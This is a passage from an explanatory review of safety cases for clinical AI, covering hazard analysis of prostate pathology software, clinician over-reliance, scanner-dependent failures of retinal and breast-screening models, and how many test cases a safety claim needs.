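The laboratory's information system holds the patient's name and the case, specimen, block and slide numbers. It uses specimen and stain codes to select the prostate slides, and removes patient identities before the slides go for analysis. A separate tool translates messages between this system and the Paige software. The result comes back through a web address for the slide, and the laboratory system uses its stored numbers to link the result to the patient.

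If the numbers do not match, the analysis may still have been correct and on time, so testing the model would not reveal the error. A misplaced cancer result can be easier to notice than a misplaced clean one, because it comes with a focus and a map that may visibly fail to fit the tissue on the screen, whereas a clean result has no picture to compare with the tissue.

The hospital's own IT specialists built the control for this risk and call it contextual launch. The laboratory system generates a unique web address for each patient, and pathologists open the AI results through that address.

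Of the other two trusts, one links the software to a specimen-tracking system. The other exports the day's images from its image store and uploads them to the cloud. When the results are outside the laboratory system, pathologists have to use an extra screen, which creates more chances to match a patient with the wrong slide.

### Five guidewords and eight hazards

The team searched these routes for hazards using SHARD, a version of the chemical industry's HAZOP method. For each flow of information, analysts use five guidewords to think of ways it could depart from what its designers intended: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. People with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds applied the guidewords to the clinical workflow and identified eight hazards.

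| Guideword | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | H1: the software calls a cancerous slide benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | H2: the software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | H3: the flag is right, but the focus is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Incorrect | H4: the flag is right, but the map covers only part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
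| Incorrect | H5: the flag is right, but the map covers benign tissue as well as the tumour | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Incorrect | H6: the flag is right, but the map covers only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H7: the flag is right, but the Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | H8: the output is delayed | Low | Negligible | Minor |

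The team found no practical meaning for "early", so that word produced no hazard.

Some of these definitions required judgement. If the focus lands on a cancerous spot but a more aggressive tumour lies elsewhere on the slide, the team does not count this as a hazard, because the focus is meant to show where cancer is most certain, not where it is most aggressive. The team also does not list a wrong tumour length as a separate hazard, because the software calculates the length from the map and the error would already count under H4, H5 or H6. For Gleason scores, the team chose the word "discrepant" over "wrong" because experts often disagree about borderline scores and the grading model was trained on human grades, so there is no undisputed answer to check it against.

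The team then applied the same guidewords to the technical workflow, with help from the IT manager of the pathology department. They identified three failures: the software cannot take in, analyse or display a slide; results come back late; and images and patients do not match. Jia and colleagues treat these as causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves. A mismatch, for example, can cause either a false negative (H1) or a false positive (H2). The team did not trace the failures back to their root causes.

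Examples from the hospital show that four of the eight hazards occur. In one patient with cancer, the software flagged a benign slide from another part of the prostate and gave it a Gleason score of 6. In a second, it flagged the right slide but put the focus on benign tissue, while the tumour, 0.6 mm long, lay elsewhere, although the map highlighted the tumour along with some benign areas. In a third, the software scored a cancer as 8, but the pathologist scored it as 7 because most of the glands were separate and well formed.

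The pathologist diagnosed the cancer in all three patients. Examples like these can only come from errors that somebody noticed. If a pathologist had accepted a false "not detected", the case would look like ordinary agreement with the software.

### Rating the risks

The team defined its own scales for probability and severity and combined them in a matrix. "Low" probability means rare or remote, and "medium" means possible but not frequent. "Significant" severity means death or permanent harm.

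| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Major risk | Major risk |
| Medium | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Major risk |
| Low | Minor risk | Minor risk | Minor risk | Moderate risk |

A hospital must reduce every major risk. It may leave a moderate risk unmitigated only if it can show that the benefits outweigh the risk. No listed hazard was rated major, so the team concluded that the hospital needed no further controls.

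Jia and colleagues define probability as the chance that the software makes the error, whether or not a patient is then harmed. Their reason is that clinicians are very good at stopping errors before they reach patients, so one would learn little about how the software behaves from figures for harm. They judge severity by the effect on the patient's care. They rate a delayed result as negligible because the pathologist can report the case without AI, although a software engineer would consider the delay a serious fault.

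Some ratings in the hazard analysis could have been justified better. A wrong Gleason score can lead to too much or too little treatment, yet the analysis gives it only a moderate severity rating. One reason given is that treatment also depends on blood tests and the stage of the cancer, which is a fair point. Another is that slides with a missed cancer never reach the grading model. That explains why a missed cancer has no grade, but it does not make a wrong grade less harmful.

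The authors based the ratings on their experience of using the system because they did not yet have enough operational data to count how often each error happened.

### A wrong spot on the right slide

The team drew a bow-tie diagram for the misplaced focus (H3). The hazard is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Risk controls are marked on the lines connecting the causes and consequences to the hazard. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit the damage once it has occurred. If all the controls are on the right, the hospital is relying on catching errors and should look for ways to prevent them.

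The cause on the left is that the detection model picks out the wrong area. Testing and validating the model should make this rarer. On the right, the tissue map shows the pathologist other suspicious areas, and training and the instructions for use warn against looking at only one spot. The pathologist is a further barrier. The possible consequence is that the cancer on the slide goes undetected.

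Jia and colleagues take that consequence from an earlier experiment. A pathologist had correctly called a slide cancerous, then saw the software's output and changed the answer to benign, even though the software had also correctly called it cancerous. But the software's focus was on benign tissue. The obvious explanation is that the pathologist looked at the marked spot, saw nothing wrong there, took the flag for a false alarm and dropped the correct diagnosis.

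Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, had 16 pathologists read each of 610 slides, first without the software and then immediately with it. In four of the 9,760 pairs of readings, a pathologist went from a correct "cancer" to an incorrect "benign". Each error came from a different pathologist, and the software had correctly flagged all four slides. Raciti and colleagues think the four were probably slips in recording the answer, though they note that in one of them the focus was in the wrong place. Nobody seems to have reported asking that pathologist what happened.

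The case is therefore weak evidence that a misplaced focus misleads people, but it is a good reason to check whether it does. The case also occurred in a second read, which is supposed to protect the pathologist's own judgement.

The version in the experiment had no tissue map. Jia and colleagues regard the map as an important new control, and they rate the severity of a misplaced focus as negligible because pathologists at the hospital have so far still found the cancer. The case of the patient with the 0.6 mm tumour supports their view, since the map showed what the focus missed. But the focus and the map both come from the detection model, so whatever causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other. A map that marks only benign tissue (H6) would appear to confirm a misplaced focus. Treating the map as an independent check would require counting how often both are wrong on the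 same slide.

Jia and colleagues write that the negligible severity rating would have to be revised if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide.

### The argument from G0 down

The safety argument uses Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal, G0, is that there are sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software in the hospital. The context is this hospital and its risk matrix, so another trust could not simply adopt the conclusion. The strategy is to address each group of hazards in turn, and then the controls for each cause.

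| Sub-goal | Hazards covered | Lowest-level claims |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Cancerous slide called benign (H1) | G5: testing, validation, instructions, training and extra staining control the model's false negatives. G6: contextual launch controls mismatches |
| G2 | Benign slide flagged (H2) | G7: similar controls deal with the model's false positives. G6 again |
| G3 | Focus, map or grade incorrect (H3 to H7) | G8: testing, validation, instructions and training control these errors, with the tissue map as an extra control for the focus |
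| G4 | Delayed output (H8) | G9: repeat requests, error messages and safe software design control failures to process slides |

Setting the argument out this way shows where it depends heavily on a single claim. G6 covers both of the hazards that could cause death or permanent harm, and contextual launch is the only control that supports it. G8 covers five hazards with nearly the same list of controls, which saves space but makes it hard to see whether, for example, training on misleading maps also prepares a pathologist for a doubtful grade.

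Jia and colleagues mark all five of the lowest-level claims as undeveloped and say that the evidence should come from the wider evaluation and from the hospital's clinical safety teams. The hospital may well hold some of that evidence, but the published safety case, which they describe as a snapshot, contains only the structure of the argument. A reader can see how someone would argue that the deployment is safe, but cannot conclude that it is.

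The hospital could gather the missing evidence for G6 by sending slides with known identities through the whole loop and counting how many results return to the wrong patient. If none of 3,000 did, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) would put the true rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This assumes that mismatches occur at random. The test could miss a fault that appears only when two slides share a number or after a software update, so the team would have to create those conditions deliberately.

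### What the development log had missed

Manufacturers keep their own log of hazards during development. Comparing the two lists shows what a second analysis in the hospital adds.

The development log listed a general hazard that the software gets the grade or quantity of cancer wrong. The hospital analysis split it into four more precise hazards. Three (H4 to H6) concern the tissue map, which the manufacturer had added to the British and European version of the detection model. The version approved in the United States lacked this feature. The fourth (H7) is the discrepant Gleason score, which arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading models together.

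The more precise definitions are useful in practice because "wrong quantity" is too vague to help a pathologist spot errors. By refining this hazard, the team identified a specific failure. When tissue cores lie very close together on a slide, the model may fail to tell them apart, mark too much tissue and so miscalculate the length of the tumour. A pathologist who knows this can measure such slides by hand.

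Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards that nobody could have identified during development, but their own comparison supports a more modest claim. Each of the four new hazards refines one already in the log, and none depends on anything specific to this hospital. The manufacturer makes both models, so it could have analysed them as a pair. Jia and colleagues also say that the log sent to the regulator is far more comprehensive than their list.

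The mismatch is the finding specific to the hospital, and it is listed as a new cause of two existing hazards, H1 and H2, rather than as a separate hazard. Removing patients' identities added a risk, and contextual launch reduced it. The team judged that these effects roughly cancel out, leaving the overall risk of H1 and H2 unchanged. They may be right, but this is an informed guess because there is no count of mismatches.

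### Where the pathologist is counted

According to Jia and colleagues, the risk ratings describe the situation with the software's own controls in place but before any clinician intervenes. Yet the controls listed for most of the hazards include the instruction that pathologists should make the final decision. This is inconsistent, because that instruction can reduce risk only through what the pathologist does.

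The problem is clearest for a missed cancer (H1). The list gives five controls: contextual launch, testing and validation of the model, training for pathologists, the instruction about the final decision, and immunohistochemistry, an extra laboratory stain that helps to distinguish cancer from benign tissue. The last three depend on the pathologist. This includes the stain because somebody has to suspect cancer before ordering it, and Raciti and colleagues point out that it is too expensive and slow to use on every biopsy. If a tired pathologist accepts a false negative from the AI without checking further, all three controls fail at once.

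The severity ratings also depend on the pathologist. A delay and a misplaced focus are rated negligible only because the pathologist can cope with them.

The verdict on false alarms (H2) could change depending on where the analysis counts the pathologist. The team rates the probability of false alarms as low. In the test by Raciti and colleagues, the software alone flagged 22 of 420 benign slides, about 5%. But a patient has many slides, and each can trigger a false alarm. In *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tested the software on biopsies from 100 consecutive patients and found a specificity of 93% per sampled region but only 78% per patient. About one in five patients without cancer therefore had at least one region wrongly flagged, although with so few patients the true figure could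 be anywhere from 11% to 36%.

It is hard to call that rare or remote. Its probability is at least medium on the team's scale, and medium probability with significant severity gives a major risk, which the hospital would have to reduce. One could reasonably argue that the severe outcome, a false diagnosis of cancer for a whole case, is much rarer because the pathologist has to agree with the software. But this argument counts the pathologist's review as a safeguard again. The team has to either raise the rating or claim explicitly, with evidence, that pathologists reject most false alarms.

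Sixteen pathologists each read the 22 falsely flagged slides, giving 352 pairs of readings. In 12 pairs, about 3%, the pathologist changed a correct "benign" to "cancer" after seeing the software's output. In many more, the pathologist asked for further tests, which takes time but protects the patient. No pathologist changed "cancer" to "benign" on any of the five slides where the software had missed the disease. Across the whole study, however, 35 readings changed from a request for more information to a wrong answer.

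These figures are encouraging, but they come from stored slides and from pathologists who had to commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's result. In the hospital, the result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks a button. This encourages pathologists to look at the tissue first, but they can click straight away.

The US regulator, the FDA, also relied on the pathologist. When it authorised the detection model, it named false negatives and false positives as the potential risks and said that evaluation by a qualified pathologist partly mitigates them. Much of the regulator's case and the hospital's therefore depends on the pathologist's review, so a weakness in that review would affect both.

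Jia and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that they could not fully evaluate how well clinicians and the software work together, and that the harm from a hazard depends on how effective clinicians are as a control. They also expect that pathologists may come to trust the software after repeatedly seeing it proved right, a tendency that experiments on automation bias have examined. They discuss this possibility under future work rather than including it among the eight hazards.

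### Starting from the clinician

The analysts missed over-reliance because they applied the guidewords to what the software sends to the pathologist. Over-reliance can occur even when that output is correct, and a long run of correct results is probably its strongest cause.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) includes the clinician in its hazard analysis. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. In STPA, a clinician who checks a diagnosis is a controller in much the same sense as the software that produced it, and either can act wrongly.

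The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here are harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses and loss of the clinician's trust. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who acts on whom and what information comes back. For each action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, do it wrongly, do it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen.

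Hagiwara and colleagues name five hazards: the clinician relies too heavily on the software, rejects its advice without considering it, receives unclear or inconsistent explanations, fails to communicate with it, or misunderstands its output. From these they derive 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to a loss. In one scenario, the software gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit how the clinician thinks about the disease, and the clinician misreads it.

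In the prostate workflow, this approach would also analyse the pathologist's decision. It would treat "the pathologist accepts a clean result without searching the slide" as an unsafe action with its own causes and controls. The guideword "early", which the hospital team set aside, would be useful too, because an AI result arrives too early, in one sense, if the pathologist sees it before forming an opinion.

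Identifying a hazard with STPA does not ensure that the control for it is effective. For example, Hagiwara and colleagues derive the constraint that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the software, but this only restates the hazard as a prohibition. Their six design guidelines are more concrete: clear explanations, visible confidence levels, further explanation on request, prompts to reflect, agreement between explanations, and an uncluttered screen. Clinicians have not yet tried the prototype interface that the researchers built to follow these guidelines.

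The study also excluded technical failures, including poor data and faults in the model, so it would not cover a result that reaches the wrong patient's record. The two analyses are therefore more useful to a hospital together, because the SHARD analysis found the mismatch and the STPA analysis covers what the pathologist does with a result.

### Can disagreement between explanations serve as a warning?

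Hagiwara and colleagues also tried to quantify one of their hazards. Several methods exist for showing why a network reached its answer, and they do not always agree. Perhaps low agreement could prompt the clinician to look more closely.

They tested this on 40 images of moles and melanomas, using an older image classifier called AlexNet. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

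agreement = area that both methods highlight / area that at least one method highlights

Identical areas score 1 and areas with no overlap score 0. The average was 0.13, so the two methods mostly highlighted different parts of the picture. Two other methods, TCAV and SHAP, scored the importance of visual concepts instead of pixels. The cosine similarity between their lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions, averaged 0.70.

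Used as a warning signal, the pixel measure would alert clinicians almost every time, and they would soon learn to ignore it. Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement, but the average score is 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so the great majority of images must fall below that threshold. In their example, the software confidently calls an unusual mole a melanoma, and a score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to check again. That score is nearly three times the average, so by this measure the explanations agreed unusually well.

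The study did not test whether diagnoses are more often wrong when the methods agree less, which a clinician would want to know. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree on mistaken reasoning and that disagreement does not prove an error.

### From hazards to tests

A hazard log is more useful when each entry leads to something engineers can measure. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Experts chose four hazards, each a case of too much or too little treatment, and wrote them as numerical rules. The researchers could then count how often clinicians had broken each rule in a set of intensive care records.

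| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid already | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

Clinicians made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions across about 984,000 decision points. The original AI would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty for each unsafe decision, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

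The penalty seems to have been fairly crude, given the size of the remaining number. The rules are crude too, because some decisions they count as unsafe were probably deliberate, such as keeping blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. The study also did not assess whether patients would have done better. Still, anyone can check the result against the rules and dispute either, which is not possible with a rating of "low".

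The hazards in the prostate log could be treated in the same way. A hospital could collect slides with closely spaced cores and set a limit on the error in tumour length. For Gleason scores, it would need more than the usual measure, weighted kappa, which gives a single figure for agreement across all grades. Jia and colleagues point out that confusing patterns 3 and 4 may harm patients more than confusing patterns 4 and 5, and a good kappa score can hide this. Separate limits for the two mistakes would show the more harmful one.

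## Tests on stored images: the analysis and the recommendation

Jia and colleagues rated the hazards of the prostate software from experience because they had too few counts of its errors. The cheapest way to get these counts is a retrospective test, in which researchers run the software on stored images from patients whose diagnosis is known. An archive can supply hundreds of cases of a disease that a clinic sees once a month. The test puts no patient at risk, and developers can repeat it after every change to the software.

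A retrospective test can show how well the image-analysis model performs on images from a given scanner or group of patients (the first handoff) and how often the recommendation is right (the second). It shows little about the later handoffs because nobody uses the test's output to treat a patient.

### The retinal results

De Fauw and colleagues tested their two-stage system on one scan from each of 997 Moorfields patients held out of the training data. They determined the correct referral from each patient's later records, which contained a final diagnosis that nobody could have known at the first visit. The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients, or 5.5%. The two best specialists, working from the same scans without notes, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The paper's statistical test does not distinguish the system's error rate from any rate between 3.9% and 7.3%, a range that includes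 both specialists' rates.

The most important result for safety is that none of the 252 patients who needed urgent referral received "observation only". Giving them that recommendation would be the worst mistake, but a patient with leaking vessels who gets a routine appointment also loses weeks of treatment.

The single network that goes straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. The tissue map therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the argument for including it depends on what clinicians and engineers can do with it.

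There is much less evidence about the map itself, because the AUCs that Picardi and Habli cited for it measure the whole pipeline. The original paper shows example maps beside hand-drawn ones, taken from a set of 224 scans. The developers had also used those scans to choose the network's settings, so they are a lenient test. Only five of the scans contain a blink and three contain a mirror artefact (a reflection of tissue from outside the frame), which is too few to judge how reliably the network recognises either.

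De Fauw and colleagues left out conditions with fewer than ten cases and scans they could not label with a diagnosis. The 5.5% therefore applies to patients whose disease was common enough to include and clear enough to label. The scans came from 32 sites and 37 machines, which is a good spread, but all the sites belonged to one London-based eye hospital.

### Two more scanners

The 997 scans came from Topcon machines. When the researchers gave the same system 116 scans from a Spectralis, made by another company, it chose the wrong referral for 46.6% of patients. The Spectralis produces a sharper picture with more contrast, and the segmentation network labelled some of the extra detail as additional layers of the retina.

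The researchers then labelled slices from 152 Spectralis scans by hand and retrained the segmentation network on scans from both machines, leaving the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. Five specialists who also had the clinical notes each made between two and four errors on the same patients.

This is good evidence for the two-stage design. Adapting the system to a new scanner required 152 partly labelled scans and no new diagnoses, whereas the original training had needed thousands. But the test included only 116 patients, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The developers also added a separate entry branch to the segmentation network for each type of scanner. The published Topcon figures come from the original network, and the Spectralis figures come from the altered one. A hospital that owns both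 machines would need to know which version it is getting and see results for that version on both.

De Fauw and colleagues also tested the original system on 61 scans from a third machine, a Cirrus, and it was wrong for 16.4% of them. Retraining with six hand-labelled Cirrus scans reduced this to 9.8%, still nearly twice the Topcon rate. In daily use, an error rate of 16.4% would probably be more dangerous than one of 46.6%, because staff could take much longer to notice it.

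The system did not move into clinics after these results. DeepMind (2018) wrote that the research would have to become a product, then pass clinical trials and receive regulatory approval. Six years after the paper, Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who led the collaboration, said that the algorithm was "still not in routine use", according to Eye on Optics' *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*. The ISRCTN trial registry lists a planned study of the system on scans from high-street optometrists, which would be a valuable test on a much healthier population. Until such results exist, the 2018 figures describe only how one version performed on scans taken between 2012 and 2017.

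### When the X-ray machine gets an upgrade

Breast screening offers much larger numbers. Screening services X-ray women who have no symptoms, and human readers recall those whose images look suspicious. In Britain, two readers assess each set of images.

Stored images from the screening service in Grampian, Scotland, show how far a change in equipment can shift an AI's output. Kheiron's software, Mia, gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the company had set the cut-off for recall in advance. At that cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of 55,916 women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The developers had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including those of Grampian's supplier, but nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine Grampian used.

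Kheiron then used some of the Grampian images to calculate a higher cut-off for the site, and this exposed another problem. On four of the five X-ray machines, the share of women Mia would have recalled jumped on a particular date.

| | Mia's monthly recall rate | First human reader's monthly recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 8.3% to 13.2% | 3.8% to 6.9% |
| After the jump | 23.8% to 38.6% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

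The technical data stored with each image showed that the cause was an upgrade to the machines' software, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed. With a separate cut-off for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 261 for the first reader.

The human readers' recall rate barely changed, so the new images apparently looked normal to them. A clinician reviewing AI output would therefore struggle to notice this kind of failure from the images. They would see more alarms, but would have to know the usual number to realise that something was wrong.

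Mia's AUC on the full set of images was 0.95, but at the company's cut-off it would have recalled almost half the women. A shift that raises nearly all the scores hardly changes their ranking, so it hardly changes the AUC. A safety case that quotes a product's AUC therefore also needs the sensitivity and recall rate at the cut-off the hospital will use, measured on the hospital's own machines running their current software.

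Sharma and Ng (2023) read the general evidence more optimistically, concluding that AI has potential as an independent reader across different screening programmes, makes of equipment and countries. Ng's address is at Kheiron, so the company had an interest in that conclusion. It can still be compatible with the Grampian results, because Mia performed respectably once its cut-offs matched the machines. But those results rule out installing the software at the factory setting and assuming that it will work.

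### The same problem in a second product

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found something similar with a system made by Google, where several of them work. They tested it on stored images from 115,973 women at five NHS services. The AI detected more cancers than the first reader but also recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%). It recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older model of X-ray machine, but 10.9% of those imaged on the newer model used in Grampian.

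The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 sites in London, where it analysed new images but nobody used the results. The stored images dated from 2015 and 2016, and the live ones from 2023. With a cut-off based on the older data, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than twice the rate of the first readers. After about two weeks, the team raised the cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images.

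Raising a cut-off also reduces sensitivity somewhat, and the silent run included too few cancers to measure by how much. There were 73, 23 of them at the first service, where a single missed cancer would change the sensitivity by more than four percentage points. A service may need years to learn that a stricter cut-off misses too many cancers, although it can see within a fortnight that its AI recalls too many women.

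Accuracy can also vary with smaller technical differences between images. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compares radiologists with the best 11 AI models from a public competition, and with a combination of those models, on 28,278 mammograms. It examines seven aspects of how each image was taken, such as the X-ray dose and how hard the machine compressed the breast. These were associated with differences of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity. The combined AI had lower specificity on images taken with higher exposure, but radiologists did not. Stronger compression was associated with lower specificity for radiologists but not for the combined AI.

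These associations in old data don't prove that changing the dose would change the result, but they suggest that people and software have trouble with different images. That difference can help a radiologist catch the AI's errors, but it also means that an image looking fine to the radiologist is weak evidence that the AI can read it.

### Which patients, and which cancers, are in the test

A test set can match the hospital's machines but not its patients. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no notable differences. But for several of these groups, the test had little chance of detecting one. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the reader's. If cancer was as common in this group as in the whole study, there were about 20 cases, so the gap amounts to a single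 cancer. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the AI is worse for these women.

Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* describes a study in the journal *Radiology*, which found that some patient characteristics could affect the results of AI screening. Derek Nguyen, one of the researchers, noted that few demographically diverse databases exist for training such systems and that the US regulator does not require diverse data for validation.

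The choice of which cancers to count changes the result even more. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the screening visit, between visits, and at the next visit three years later. By this count, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the same AI's sensitivity on the same images was 91.3%.

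Both figures are correct. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the first visit, so 54.1% may understate the AI's performance. But the higher figure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, and a patient would most want a machine's help with those. A test that treats the original readers' decisions as the right answers cannot show whether the AI misses the same cancers they did. A safety case needs to state which count it uses, particularly when it compares two products.

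De Fauw and colleagues had the same problem with the additional findings in each eye, such as small holes in the macula. Except for new vessel growth, they had no later record to confirm or rule these out, so they used a majority vote of the eight clinicians. All eight agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with all the information available. An error rate measured against their vote therefore partly reflects how often experts disagree.

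### Two good models in a row

Developers usually report results per image, but patients have several images. Suppose a detection model for tissue slides has a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags one healthy slide in 20. If a healthy patient has 12 slides and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

| Slides per healthy patient | Chance of at least one false flag |
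|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 24 | 71% |

To keep the chance at 5% for a patient with 12 slides, the model would need a specificity of about 99.6% per slide.

Errors within a patient are not independent. If harmless inflammation looks like cancer on one of a patient's slides, it may well do so on the others, so false flags cluster in fewer patients. Da Silva and colleagues reported that the prostate software had 93% specificity per region and 78% per patient, which is what one would expect with between three and four independent regions per patient. If the patients had more regions than that, the errors must have clustered. No formula can replace counting errors per patient, because treatment decisions are made per patient.

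A second model adds a difficulty. Suppose that a grading model is tested alone on 1,000 cancerous slides, 800 with large tumours and 200 with small ones. It correctly grades 90% of the large tumours and 60% of the small ones, 840 in all, so its makers report 84% accuracy. In the clinic, it receives only the slides that the detection model flags. Suppose that the detection model flags 99% of the slides with large tumours, 70% of those with small ones, and 5% of the 9,000 benign slides that arrive with them.

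| | Slides | Flagged, and so graded | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumour | 800 | 792 | 713 |
| Small tumour | 200 | 140 | 84 |
| Benign | 9,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,382 | 797 |

The grading model is correct on 85% of the cancerous slides that reach it, slightly better than in its test, because the detection model has filtered out some of the hard ones. But a third of the slides it grades are benign, so only 58% of the 1,382 grades that the pathologist sees are correct. The makers' 84% was valid for their test slides, but the model never receives that mix of slides in practice. These numbers are invented, but at the hospital that Jia and colleagues studied, the software did give a Gleason score to a benign slide.

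A second stage can also overturn correct decisions made at an earlier one. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports a test of an AI on 2,257 breast examinations that human readers had already recalled. The readers had correctly recalled 295 of 305 cancers. Adding the AI as a filter after them reduced the share of women with a false alarm from 89.9% to 62.0%, but it also reduced sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, so about 17 more cancers were missed. It is up to the screening service to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. A test of the AI on ordinary screening images would not have shown the trade-off, because it depends on which women the readers had recalled.

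The retinal system's classification network was trained on the segmentation network's maps, mistakes included, so it may have learned to compensate for that network's usual mistakes. A better segmentation network would make different mistakes, and this compensation might no longer help. The Spectralis result is reassuring because the classification network worked well with maps from a retrained segmentation network. Each new version would still need a test of the whole pipeline.

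Finding out which network causes the errors requires another kind of test. Engineers could give the classification network perfect hand-drawn maps and count how many fewer errors it makes than with automatic maps. The difference would be the share of the errors that comes from the maps. Drawing these maps takes a lot of work. De Fauw and colleagues estimate that labelling a few slices in each of 877 scans took as much work as labelling 21 scans completely. Complete maps for only 100 test scans would take nearly five times the work that went into the original training maps.

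An easier method is to plant errors. An engineer could erase the label for new vessels from the maps of urgent patients and see how many the system still refers urgently. If the fluid around the vessels is enough to trigger an urgent referral, the pipeline tolerates that mistake. If the recommendation falls to "routine", the safety case needs stronger evidence that the segmentation network rarely misses the vessels.

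### How many cases a claim needs

Finding no errors in a test does not mean that the system makes none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n diseased cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation on the right is the divide-by-three rule from the test for mismatched patients, solved for n. For a miss rate of 1%, n is 299. A perfect score on 300 diseased cases therefore supports the claim that the system misses fewer than about one case in 100. If the system misses any, the test has to be larger to support the same claim.

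| Misses in the test | Diseased cases needed to claim a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Healthy cases do not count towards these totals. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, screening found cancer in about 0.8% of women. At that rate, a service would need images from about 40,000 women to collect 300 such cancers through ordinary screening. Researchers can instead pick out the cancers from an archive, which is a great advantage of stored images, provided they calculate the share of false alarms from a sample with the normal mix of patients.

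In the retinal test, none of the 252 urgent patients was sent to "observation only". By the same formula, this result supports a miss rate below about 1.2%. DeepMind reported more than 1,000 scan referrals a day to Moorfields. If a quarter of them were urgent, as in the test set, a miss rate of 1.2% would mean three patients a day sent home with untreated new vessels. Nothing in the results suggests that this would happen, but the test is too small to exclude it. For the Spectralis, only 34 of the 116 patients needed urgent referral, so even if none were missed, the miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

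De Fauw and colleagues did plan the size of their test. They calculated that they needed 553 patients to measure sensitivity and specificity to within five percentage points. A standard formula gives that number if the expected sensitivity is 90% and a quarter of the patients have the disease:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 diseased patients, and 138.3 / 0.25 ≈ 553 patients in all

The sample of 997 patients was well above the target. A margin of five points is suitable for a comparison with clinicians, but supporting a claim about a rare and serious error requires many more cases.

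The cases also have to be independent and relevant. Twelve slides from one patient are not separate tests of whether the system can recognise that patient's disease. The 9,760 pairs of readings that Raciti and colleagues collected came from only 610 slides, so they provide more evidence about pathologists than about the software. Every group for which the safety case makes its own claim, such as patients with cataracts or those scanned on a second machine, needs its own 300 cases.

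A scanner software upgrade can make much of the collection obsolete. After the upgrade in Grampian, the images from the new software version contained too few cancers to set a reliable cut-off, and Kheiron needed 35 more cancer cases from one of the machines. A hospital would do well to keep a store of labelled local images and run them again whenever the AI changes. The old images don't help when the scanner changes, because they were taken before the change.

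### Passing difficult cases to a clinician

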